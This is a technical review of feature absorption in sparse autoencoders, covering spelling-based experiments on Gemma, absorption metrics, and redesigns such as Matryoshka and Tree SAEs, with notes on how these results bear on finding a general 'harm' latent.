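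Without a sparsity penalty, an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs perfectly and still miss the true features. Take two features $a$ and $b$ at right angles, and three latents whose encoder and decoder vectors are $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$. On $a$, the first two latents fire at 0.71 and their contributions add up to $a$. On $b$, the first and third do the same. The reconstruction is perfect, though every latent is at least 45 degrees away from both features. An L1 penalty would rule out this dictionary, because its activations sum to 1.41 on each of these inputs, while those of the true features would sum to 1. Sparsity thus helps to identify features that occur independently, even though it causes absorption when they are nested.

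They attribute absorption to points where training can get stuck. In one of their examples, a latent for dogs should respond to border collies, golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. They prove that if a set of latents can each respond to all the sub-concepts of one parent, then at least one sub-concept of any parent can split off into its own latent, leaving, say, a border collie latent and a latent for the other three breeds. They also prove that patterns in which some latent responds to several features can be partial minima, points where adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone no longer lowers the loss. On this account, absorption has a higher loss than the best solution, whereas in the toy model above it is the best solution.

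Another difference is that the parent has its own direction in the toy model but doesn't need one in Tang and colleagues' proof. In their theorem, a "dog" latent is one that responds to a group of breeds, so a latent for "dogs except border collies" could arise in a model that only has directions for breeds. The theorem therefore explains how a gap could form whether or not the model has a general concept of dogs.

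It also rests on the strong assumptions that features are independent and rare enough to treat as occurring one at a time, which excludes a child feature that always occurs with its parent. Tang and colleagues give no guarantee about where gradient descent ends up.

Their proposed remedy, feature anchoring, adds a term to the loss that pulls some latents towards directions the researcher already knows. They tested it on synthetic data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each absent 99% of the time. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with some latent was above 0.95, and scored only features they had not used as anchors. Anchoring raised recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% for a TopK SAE and from 84.8% to 89.4% for a batch TopK SAE, but recovery stayed at zero for an ordinary ReLU SAE. In another experiment, they report that anchoring raised a ReLU SAE's recovery of 800 features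 from 0 to 100%, but the average best match was only 0.436, so the cut-off for recovery must have been far looser than 0.95.

These features were independent, so the benchmark doesn't test whether anchoring prevents absorption. If we used anchoring for harm, we would also be assuming the answer to our question. We would have to supply a harm direction, probably the average over many harmful requests, and that average exists even if the model has ten separate categories of harm and no general concept of it. Finding a latent near that direction after training would only show that the anchoring term had worked.

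### When "absorption" means the reverse

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive an exact boundary for what they also call absorption, but they mean nearly the opposite. Child concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into a shared "fruit" direction, so the general latent fires and the specific ones disappear, whereas in the sense used so far, the specific latent fires and the general one does not.

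Their model has a parent direction $v$ and children $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are directions of length 1 at right angles to $v$ and to one another, and $\alpha$ sets how distinctive each child is. With $k$ children present, the activation is $kv$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of their $r_i$. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. There are two simple ways to encode the activation:

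- One latent per child gives no error and costs $\lambda k$.
- A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ but loses everything distinctive about the children, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$.

The parent latent is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda < \lambda k$, which rearranges to

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For three children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is at $\lambda = 0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 0.9 with the child latents and 1.05 with the parent latent, so the children stay separate. At $\lambda = 0.45$, the loss is 1.35 with the child latents and 1.2 with the parent latent, so the children collapse into the parent. With only one child present, the parent latent never gives the lower loss.

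Below the boundary, the result looks much more like absorption in the usual sense, because every child latent contains $v$ and there is no parent latent. The dictionary a person might prefer, with one latent for $v$ and one for each $r_i$, needs $k + 1$ latents for a perfect reconstruction, while the child latents need only $k$. Depending on the penalty, this model therefore favours either losing the child latents or merging the parent into them, and never favours separate latents for both.

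On simulated data, the predicted boundary was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings, but this check compared the same two strategies as the prediction, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched strategies within one latent of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a real model is mixed. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues registered in advance a prediction that the correlation in Pythia-160m, a small open language model, would be −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41. They then developed a different measure, based on decoder directions for whole families of words, and tested it unchanged on new families. The correlations were −0.605 in one layer and −0.914 in another. Adding the parent's direction to the residual stream moved the model towards the parent category by the same median amount as adding the child's, so the experiment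 didn't isolate a parent direction that the model uses.

### Training doesn't always reach the optimum

Plascencia looked for absorption in a much more crowded space, with 256 features in 64 dimensions, forming 128 possible parent-and-child pairs. The experiment varied the share of pairs that were nested, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size. Each trained SAE could recover all the features or merge some of them. A latent counted as a merger if it lay close to a mixture of two features and clearly apart from each.

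Neither happened in any of the 200 carefully controlled training runs, or in any of the 3,300 runs that used less compute and covered every combination of settings. There were no mergers even when every pair was nested. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but the typical feature's best match among the latents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. Doubling the length of training made almost no difference in the one setting where it was tested.

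These results don't show that absorption is rare, because a latent can only have a gap if it represents the parent, and hardly any latents here represented anything in particular. The SAEs were also barely sparse. In the setting with the best matches among dictionaries of 256 latents, about 115 latents fired on each input, although only about six features were present. The experiment does show that a proof about the best dictionary doesn't establish which dictionary training will find, and that near-perfect reconstruction is no evidence of having found the right features.

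### The same firing pattern with and without a harm direction

The toy model shows that a general direction can be present at full strength while the latent that represents it is inactive. So if a harm latent does not activate, that is poor evidence that the model lacks a general concept of harm. But the researchers built the general direction into the toy model, and the mathematics does not imply that a language model has one for harm.

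The triangle inequality implies that the firing pattern can be the same in the shared and separate cases. If each request belongs to exactly one of the ten kinds of harm, category $i$ has the activation $p + c_i$ in the shared case. The dictionary with the lowest L1 penalty then has one latent per category, pointing along $(p + c_i)/\sqrt{2}$. It has no general harm latent, because adding one would raise the penalty on each request from 1.41 to 2. In the separate case, the dictionary with the lowest penalty also has one latent per category, pointing along $d_i$. In both cases, only the latent for the request's category fires on each harmful request.

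The two dictionaries differ only in their decoder directions and in how strongly their latents fire. The cosines between decoder directions match those between the categories, 0.5 in the shared case and 0 in the separate case. If an SAE absorbed a general harm direction so thoroughly that no latent represented it on its own, the SAE would still contain that direction, spread across the decoders of its latents for fraud, violence, poison and other harms.

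## Absorption measured inside language models

Testing a real SAE for absorption requires a concept whose labels nobody disputes. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. A computer can label the whole vocabulary without error, and "short" always implies "starts with S". The model can identify the first letter only from what it learned about spelling, because it receives "short" as a single numbered token rather than five letters.

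Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on it. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Each prompt listed solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unsolved one. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the word in the unsolved example, trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, and ran their tests on the other 20%.

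For each letter they then picked the latent whose encoder vector was closest in direction to the probe. Choosing the latent that best classified the letter gave nearly identical results. None of the SAEs matched the probes. In very sparse SAEs, which have a low L0, the latents had high precision (when they fired, the word usually did begin with the letter) but low recall (they missed many words that did). In denser SAEs, the latents had low precision but high recall. The average F1, which combines precision and recall, was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and the latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

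The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by setting the true letter's latent to zero and turning on the latent for another letter. In the best SAEs this worked fairly well on average, but the answer switched completely for some words and didn't change at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since setting a latent to zero does nothing where it was already zero. Chanin and colleagues did not report whether the words whose answers didn't change were the absorbed ones.

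### The word "short"

The clearest case comes from an SAE on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most S words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

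Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually fires. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by this cosine, so latent 1085 adds about as much of the S direction to "short" as latent 6510 usually adds to other S words.

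Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses that contribution. When they insert an SAE into a running model, they add its reconstruction error back, so that nothing changes until they alter a latent. Setting latent $i$ to zero then changes the activation from $x$ to

$$x - z_i d_i .$$

On "short", doing this to latent 1085 lowered the model's logit for S (its raw score for that answer) by more than 6 relative to the average logit for the other 25 letters. Doing it to any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. A drop of 6 logits makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong letter.

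This alone doesn't show that the S direction matters, because latent 1085 also contains whatever else the model represents about "short". So the researchers removed the component along the probe direction $p$ from the latent before setting it to zero. The activation then becomes

$$x - z_i\big(d_i - (d_i \cdot p)\,p\big).$$

This edit deletes everything in latent 1085 except its S component, and it no longer had a significant effect on the answer.

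The two edits rule out the possibility that the model had a separate fact for each word, with a direct link from "short" to the answer S and no use for a general S direction. In that case, the second edit would have been nearly as damaging as the first, because it deletes the information specific to the word. Instead, the model's answer depended on a direction that the probe had learned mostly from other S words. The model therefore has the parent concept on "short", in about the usual amount, and its later layers use it, so the SAE is responsible for latent 6510 not firing.

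### Counting absorbed tokens

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a procedure:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. To allow for feature splitting, the procedure adds a latent if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that begin with the letter and that the probe classifies correctly, but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, pick 200 at random.
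3. Estimate how much the model's answer would change if each active latent were zero. The researchers used integrated gradients, an approximation that is cheaper than testing every latent separately.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest harmful effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate for the letter is then

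$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of the letter's words that the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at examples. They report similar results with other reasonable values, from 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 gain, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead.

The cosine threshold excludes very little. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates in its residual stream, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.021$, and about one random direction in nine would pass. Most of the absorbing latents had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15, well above what is typical for random directions, but the lead of 1.0 required in step 4 accounts for most of the exclusions.

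The procedure also leaves out the second edit from the "short" case. It checks that the absorbing latent matters to the answer and that it overlaps with the probe, but not that it matters *because* of the overlap. The answer for some of the words it counts could therefore depend on information about the particular word. But the rate also misses cases where two latents share the absorption or where the main latent still fires weakly, and Chanin and colleagues think it is probably an underestimate.

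The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including smaller sets of SAEs that they trained themselves on two small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The rate showed no clear trend across layers.

The measurements stop at layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model's attention mechanism copies information about the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In later layers, changing a latent at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, so the procedure would detect no absorption even if it were present. Chanin and colleagues expect that absorption continues in those layers, but their method can't confirm it.

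### From ablation to projection

*SAEBench* replaced ablation, the practice of setting latents to zero and watching the output, with a measurement that doesn't need the output at all. It works out how much of the probe direction each latent supplies. Let $p$ be the probe direction with length 1, and let

$$M = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{main}} z_i \, d_i \cdot p, \qquad A = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{absorbing}} z_i \, d_i \cdot p .$$

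If the probe classifies a word correctly and the main latents supply less than the full amount $x \cdot p$ in the residual stream, the word's absorption score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M} .$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The benchmark averages this over all the words that the probe gets right.

The new score works in every layer, runs faster, and doesn't require a model that can answer the question. It also counts partial absorption. In the toy example where the parent's latent supplied 0.22 of the parent direction and the child's latent supplied the other 0.78, the score is 0.78, while the ablation method counts no absorption because the parent's latent fired. The benchmark's developers inspected real SAEs by hand and found some in which most cases of absorption involved a weakly firing main latent, several absorbing latents, or both.

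With the default settings, however, $A$ includes every other active latent with a positive component along $p$, no matter how small, and leaves out latents with a negative component. Accidental overlaps that would largely cancel in the reconstruction therefore add up in the score.

Researchers also use a stricter measure called full absorption, and *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports its rate separately from the mean absorption fraction. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), full absorption requires all the main latents to be inactive and a single other latent to supply at least 40% of the probe direction, with a cosine of at least 0.025.

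Neither version tests whether the model uses the direction. A probe can find a direction that later layers ignore, and latents can divide up that direction like any other. This matters less for first letters, because the earlier ablations showed that the model uses the letter direction, but a new concept lacks that evidence. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a small individual study by Jakub Dvořák, applied both methods to whether a word has a capital letter. The projection method found absorption in 12% of cases, against 3% for random directions, while the ablation method found none in 727 words on Gemma 2 2B or in 273 on the larger 9B model. However, capitalization was the only property outside spelling with enough data to test.

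We also know little about how noisy absorption scores are. Chanin audited six of the measures in *SAEBench* and found two unfit for evaluating SAEs, but left out the absorption measure because it detects one specific failure rather than general quality.

The benchmark confirms the trends in width and L0. As width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in all seven SAE designs, though only slightly in one. A higher L0 reduced it. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma, the measures that rely on labelled concepts behaved differently. The developers attribute this to the smaller model's poorer representation of concepts such as spelling. If they are right, an absorption score depends on how well the model represents the concept as well as on the SAE.

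### Are the absorbing latents children?

Zhang and colleagues dispute the usual account of absorption, in which a narrow latent takes over from a general one. They applied the strict projection criterion to the 36 SAEs in their study, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption was highest in a TopK SAE with 65,000 latents, at 22 to 32% for an L0 of 20 to 40. In total, they found 7,067 latents that absorbed a letter on at least three test tokens.

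None of these latents was a child of the letter's main latent. In 99.99% of cases the two were incomparable, meaning neither was a child of the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts, neither of which contains the other. It looks like a child latent taking over from its parent because researchers use a human label, "starts with S", to measure it, and neither latent matches that label.

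The 99.99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Zhang and colleagues call one latent a child of another if the second fires on at least 70% of the tokens that activate the first. A latent that fully absorbs its parent fails this test by definition, because the parent's latent never fires on the same tokens. In the four-feature toy model, for example, the child feature never occurs without the parent feature, but their latents never fire together, so the test would classify them as incomparable. A latent that absorbs its parent on only a few of its tokens could still pass, so the definition doesn't entirely determine the result. But the figure can't show whether the underlying concepts are nested.

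A better argument is that about half of the tokens that activate an absorbing latent don't start with the letter in question. Many of these latents represent a word together with its translations. One fires on "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor", so it can't be a child of "starts with L". The latent for the fragment "st", which absorbed many of the tokens the S latent missed, isn't a child of "starts with S" either, because only 56% of the tokens it fired on began with S.

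The "st" latent's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.476 with the S probe, about four times that of the "short" latent. On eight example tokens, it supplied between 1.14 and 2.05 times the entire S component of the residual stream, so the rest of the reconstruction would have to offset the excess. The SAE may have merged an S direction into this latent, or the model's own direction for "st" may already point partly towards S. The projection criterion can't distinguish these explanations, and Zhang and colleagues did not run ablations. Their reading is plausible for "st", but the "short" latent still looks like a child that has absorbed its parent.

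They also show that most of the tokens a letter's latent misses aren't cases of absorption. Only 19% of those that each letter's most specific latent missed met the criterion. Many of the missed tokens weren't English, such as the Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the B latent missed. Even among those that the probe classified correctly, other latents had absorbed only 1 in 84. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the model itself represents the first letter of these words weakly.

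A harm latent could fail to activate for the same reason. A model might have a general harm direction, but its representation of a request for a fake invoice might have only a small component along that direction. A better SAE would then give the harm latent a small activation, and the weakness would be in the model's representation of the request.

When absorption occurs, it is spread across many latents. In the 65,000-latent TopK SAE at an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Repairing the S latent by adding other latents to it would therefore require finding many of them.

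### The letter is still in the residual stream

Even if Zhang and colleagues are right about what the absorbing latents represent, a letter latent's failure to fire doesn't show that the model lacks information about the letter. Their linear probes on the same layer identified the first letter of test tokens with 95.8% accuracy.

The SAE's encoder also usually detected the letter. A TopK SAE computes a score for every latent and keeps only the highest $K$. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a narrower latent fired and the letter's latent did not. At $K = 20$, the letter's latent had a positive score on 85 to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12% for a random latent. So it usually didn't fire because other latents scored higher. At $K = 80$ and above, it typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th, and was therefore not always close to the cutoff.

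The relation between a letter's latent and the narrower latents also depends on how sparse the SAE is. The table shows three TopK SAEs from Zhang and colleagues, each with 65,000 latents and all trained on the same layer of the same model. A latent counts as "narrower" if at least half of its tokens start with the letter.

| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter tokens absorbed (all letters pooled) | 41% | 3% | 0% |
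| Chance that the letter's latent fires when a narrower latent does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Precision of the letter's latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the letter's latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Number of letters for which it fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

The model's representation of spelling is the same in every column, so the fall in absorption from 41% to zero comes from the SAEs. But the last column, at an L0 of 640, is no improvement, because only 16% of the tokens on which a letter's latent fires begin with that letter. On average, a letter's latent fires on at least half of the tokens that begin with each of about nine letters.

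A low absorption rate can also mean that there was nothing to absorb. The ReLU SAEs in the study had much lower rates than the TopK SAEs, never exceeding 7.8%, but the sparsest of them had no proper latent for a letter. Their best latents fired on only 9 to 70% of a letter's words, and no other latent supplied the letter on the rest.

An absorption rate for harm is therefore hard to interpret without the precision and recall of the harm latent. A rate near zero could come from an SAE with a good harm latent, one whose "harm" latent also fires on many harmless requests, or one with no harm latent.

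### From letters to values

Most work on absorption still tests for it using the first letters of words. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a new design for learning hierarchies, takes its absorption test from the original spelling task. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* measures absorption on families of concepts in GPT-2 as well as on first letters.

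Some evidence also suggests that general latents can survive alongside specific ones when the hierarchy concerns meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that most tokens activating their latents for Reuters and CNN also activated a latent for news media. They examined similar pairs in which the broader latent fired on less than 1% of tokens. In 70% of these pairs, descriptions written by a language model confirmed on new tokens that the narrower concept was a kind of the broader one. Because they selected pairs that fire together, the result doesn't show how often absorption stops the broader latent from firing with the narrower one, but it does show that absorption isn't inevitable when one concept falls under another.

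No published study appears to have measured absorption directly on harm, toxicity or moral concepts. The claim that SAEs absorb a general concept of harm as they absorb first letters is an inference from results on spelling tasks.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to a direct measurement. They studied which latents change when a prompt's wording or formatting changes but the request stays the same. In all 27 SAEs they tested, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper changed the latents more than small edits to words or punctuation did. They then trained linear safety classifiers on the SAE latents of two models, using 1,800 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix. For each prompt and type of change, they picked up to 20 latents that shifted strongly and consistently. On new variants of the prompt, these accounted for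 43% of the total size of the latents' effects on the classifier's score in one model and 56% in the other.

A latent that helps detect a harmful request may activate or not depending on the text around the request. This is a different problem from absorption, because Mei and Ma did not test whether a general harm latent is inactive while a narrower latent supplies the harm direction. But anyone who finds a harm latent inactive on a fake invoice should try the same request in several formats before drawing conclusions about fraud.

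Part of the inference from spelling to harm is well supported, because the mechanism doesn't depend on letters. It requires a general direction that regularly occurs with more specific ones, and an SAE that benefits from using fewer latents. If a model has a general harm direction, we should expect many SAEs to absorb at least some of it. The spelling results don't show whether the model has such a direction. In the "short" case, the silent latent counted as an SAE error only after the researchers had separately established that Gemma has a general S direction and uses it.

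The existing metrics would also be harder to apply to harm. People don't always agree on whether a request is harmful, as they do on the first letter of "short". The harm in a request may depend on a whole paragraph rather than a single token. The spelling task has one correct answer whose logit researchers can track. The nearest equivalent for harm is whether the model refuses, which may depend on other things.

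The two edits from the "short" case could still be adapted. A researcher could fit a harm direction on every category except fraud, so that fraud can't contribute to it, and find the latent that fires on the fake invoice. The first edit would remove the latent's whole contribution, and the second would remove all of it except the component along the harm direction. If the model represents fraud separately, the fraud latent has almost no component along that direction, and the two edits should affect refusal about equally. If the model refuses because of a general harm component that the SAE has merged into the fraud latent, the first edit should reduce refusals and the second should have little effect.

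## Changing the dictionary while the model stays the same

Training a new SAE doesn't change the language model's activations. If one SAE has a gap in its latent for a general concept, and another SAE trained on the same layer and text does not, the activations can't be the only cause. Raising the L0 removed absorption of first letters in one set of SAEs, but the letter latents then fired on far too many other words. Redesigned SAEs allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the L0 and the number of latents fixed and change only how they train the dictionary.

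### Nested dictionaries

The best-studied redesign is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each activation $x$, training goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes all the latents and keeps the strongest, as in a batch TopK SAE.
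2. The decoder reconstructs $x$ from the first 2,048 latents alone.
3. It does the same with the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536.
4. The loss is the sum of the five squared errors, plus a small term that stops latents from going permanently silent.

Writing $\hat{x}_m$ for the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 .$$

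Suppose the latent for the parent direction $p$ is in the first group and the latent for the child direction $c$ is in a later one. On the input $p + c$, if the parent's latent is silent, the first group reconstructs neither direction and the squared error is 2. If the parent's latent fires at strength 1, the first group reconstructs $p$ and the error is 1. The full dictionary can reconstruct $p + c$ perfectly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds no reconstruction error in an ordinary SAE, but in a Matryoshka SAE it adds error to every reconstruction that includes the parent's latent but not the child's.

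In Gemma, Bussmann and colleagues compared their Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary ones trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05 in the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 in the batch TopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the batch TopK SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

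Another example involves a concept based on meaning, in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-word latent that still fired on "Lily".

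*SAEBench* supports the main result. Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores of the seven designs at the usual L0 of 40 to 200, and they were the one design whose scores barely worsened with width. They came fifth on reconstruction at an L0 below 100. Above 200, they were often no better than the others.

The most convincing evidence that training causes the gaps comes from varying the strength of the remedy. When Bussmann and colleagues gave more weight to the full dictionary's error, or used three groups instead of five, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better but absorption got worse. With ten groups, absorption improved slightly, but the reconstructions got worse and the latents became less interpretable. Only the SAE's settings changed, so most of the first-letter absorption must come from the SAE.

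A harm latent might not benefit as much. The nested loss protects a parent only from children in later groups. If the general harm latent and the fraud latent both end up in the last group, only the full dictionary's reconstruction includes either of them, so absorption again adds no reconstruction error. Frequent features tend to fill the early groups because they reduce the error most. Every English word has a first letter, but harmful requests are rare in ordinary web text, so a harm latent could easily end up in a late group.

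### Building the hierarchy into the encoder

*Tree SAE* uses a stricter method. It arranges latents in layers and assigns each latent below the top layer a parent. A child latent can fire only if its parent does:

$$z^*_{\text{child}} = z_{\text{child}} \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[z^*_{\text{parent}} > 0\big].$$

A latent therefore can't fire in place of its assigned parent, because it can fire only when that parent does. A latent elsewhere in the tree still could. Training also uses a nested loss like the Matryoshka SAE's, and occasionally moves latents that never fire to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

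The experiments used GPT-2 small and SAEs with about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and less than ordinary TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed the activations better than both. Their main drawback was that more of their latents never fired.

Forcing two latents to fire together doesn't make them related. One latent in a Tree SAE responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". One of its apparent children fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was faintly active on those words. A harm latent could likewise fire whenever a fraud latent does without the two being related. The paper therefore also requires the parent's decoder direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect when the child fires, and checked whether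 the decoder directions of both latents were among the five closest to the probe.

An SAE design meant for hierarchies can make absorption worse. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced matching pursuit SAEs, which choose one latent at a time, subtract its contribution, and choose the next to fit what remains. They recovered a hierarchy in synthetic data. In the GPT-2 comparison, they gave the best reconstructions of the four designs but had more absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE.

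### Feature hedging

A dictionary can also be too narrow. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features, a parent and a child. The parent was present in 25% of the activations, and the child in a fifth of those. The latent learned the parent's direction with about a quarter as much of the child's mixed in, although ideally it would have represented the parent alone. They call this mixing feature hedging.

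A short calculation reproduces that quarter. If the latent's decoder direction $v$ has length 1, the best it can do on an input $x$ is $(v \cdot x)\,v$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (v \cdot x)^2$. Ignoring the SAE's bias terms, the best $v$ is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot x)^2\big] = 0.20\,(v \cdot p)^2 + 0.05\,(v \cdot p + v \cdot c)^2 .$$

The maximum is at $v \cdot c \approx 0.24\,(v \cdot p)$. Mixing in the child lowers the average error from 0.050 to 0.038. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the child is present only when the latent is already firing.

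Absorption leaves a general latent's decoder direction intact, but hedging mixes correlated features into both the encoder and the decoder. Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption makes hedging worse. Any correlation between features can cause hedging, even without a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one may include a negative component of the other.

To measure hedging in Gemma, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions and with an SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. Such movement suggests that the old latents had been carrying part of the new features. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even with 65,536. In one case they added a single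 latent, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but make hedging worse, because their inner groups are narrow dictionaries. The same researchers tried to balance the two by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave almost perfect latents. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. Even with the best compromise weight, the parent's latent contained some of the most common child's direction and was partly suppressed when the rarest child was present. A general harm latent could likewise have a decoder direction that leans towards common kinds of harm and an encoder that responds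 too weakly to rare ones.

They tested this on Gemma with five groups, an L0 of 40 and ten seeds for each setting. Results were best when each group had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This weighting beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on feature splitting, on detecting concepts with few latents, and on a test of how selectively latents affect probes, while absorption stayed low. The gain on the probe test counts for less, because that test is one of the two *SAEBench* measures that Chanin's later audit found unfit.

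### No single right dictionary

If there were one correct list of features, we might expect a large enough SAE to find it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Adding a latent from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction if the smaller SAE had been missing that information, and made it worse if the smaller SAE already represented it. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

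Many of the other latents in larger SAEs represented combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents and activate two for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has no separate latents for "blue" and "square".

To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE described each of the original SAE's 49,152 latents with about four of its own 2,304, and explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Absorption would predict the last part, because a latent for "Einstein" that replaces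 a "starts with E" latent must also represent the first letter.

A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the correct original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. When Bussmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of a batch TopK SAE but only 42% in those of a Matryoshka SAE, so the Matryoshka latents have less in common with each other.

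So whether "harm" has its own latent may depend on the size of the dictionary. A small SAE may have a general harm latent, while a large one has latents only for particular kinds of harm. We would learn little about the model from this difference. We would learn more by breaking down the large SAE's fraud, poison and violence latents, particularly if they shared a component.

### Different seeds, different latents

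Two SAEs with the same design, size and training data can still differ if they start from different random weights. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls a type of SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data always give almost the same dictionary and latent activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

They prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders sharing the same dictionary can reconstruct the inputs equally well while activating different latents. Absorption gives a simple example. Suppose a dictionary contains a general direction $p$, a child direction $c$ and the merged direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. One encoder can represent $p + c$ with the first two latents, and another with the merged latent alone. The dictionary contains a clean general latent in both cases, but only the first encoder activates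 it when the child is present.

In practice, SAEs from different training runs agree only partly. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, with 40 active on each token, and paired latents across runs by decoder direction. The overlap in the table is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

| Type of SAE | Reconstruction error | Overlap in active latents | Average cosine of paired directions |
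|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| TopK that allows negative activations | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| The same, with a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

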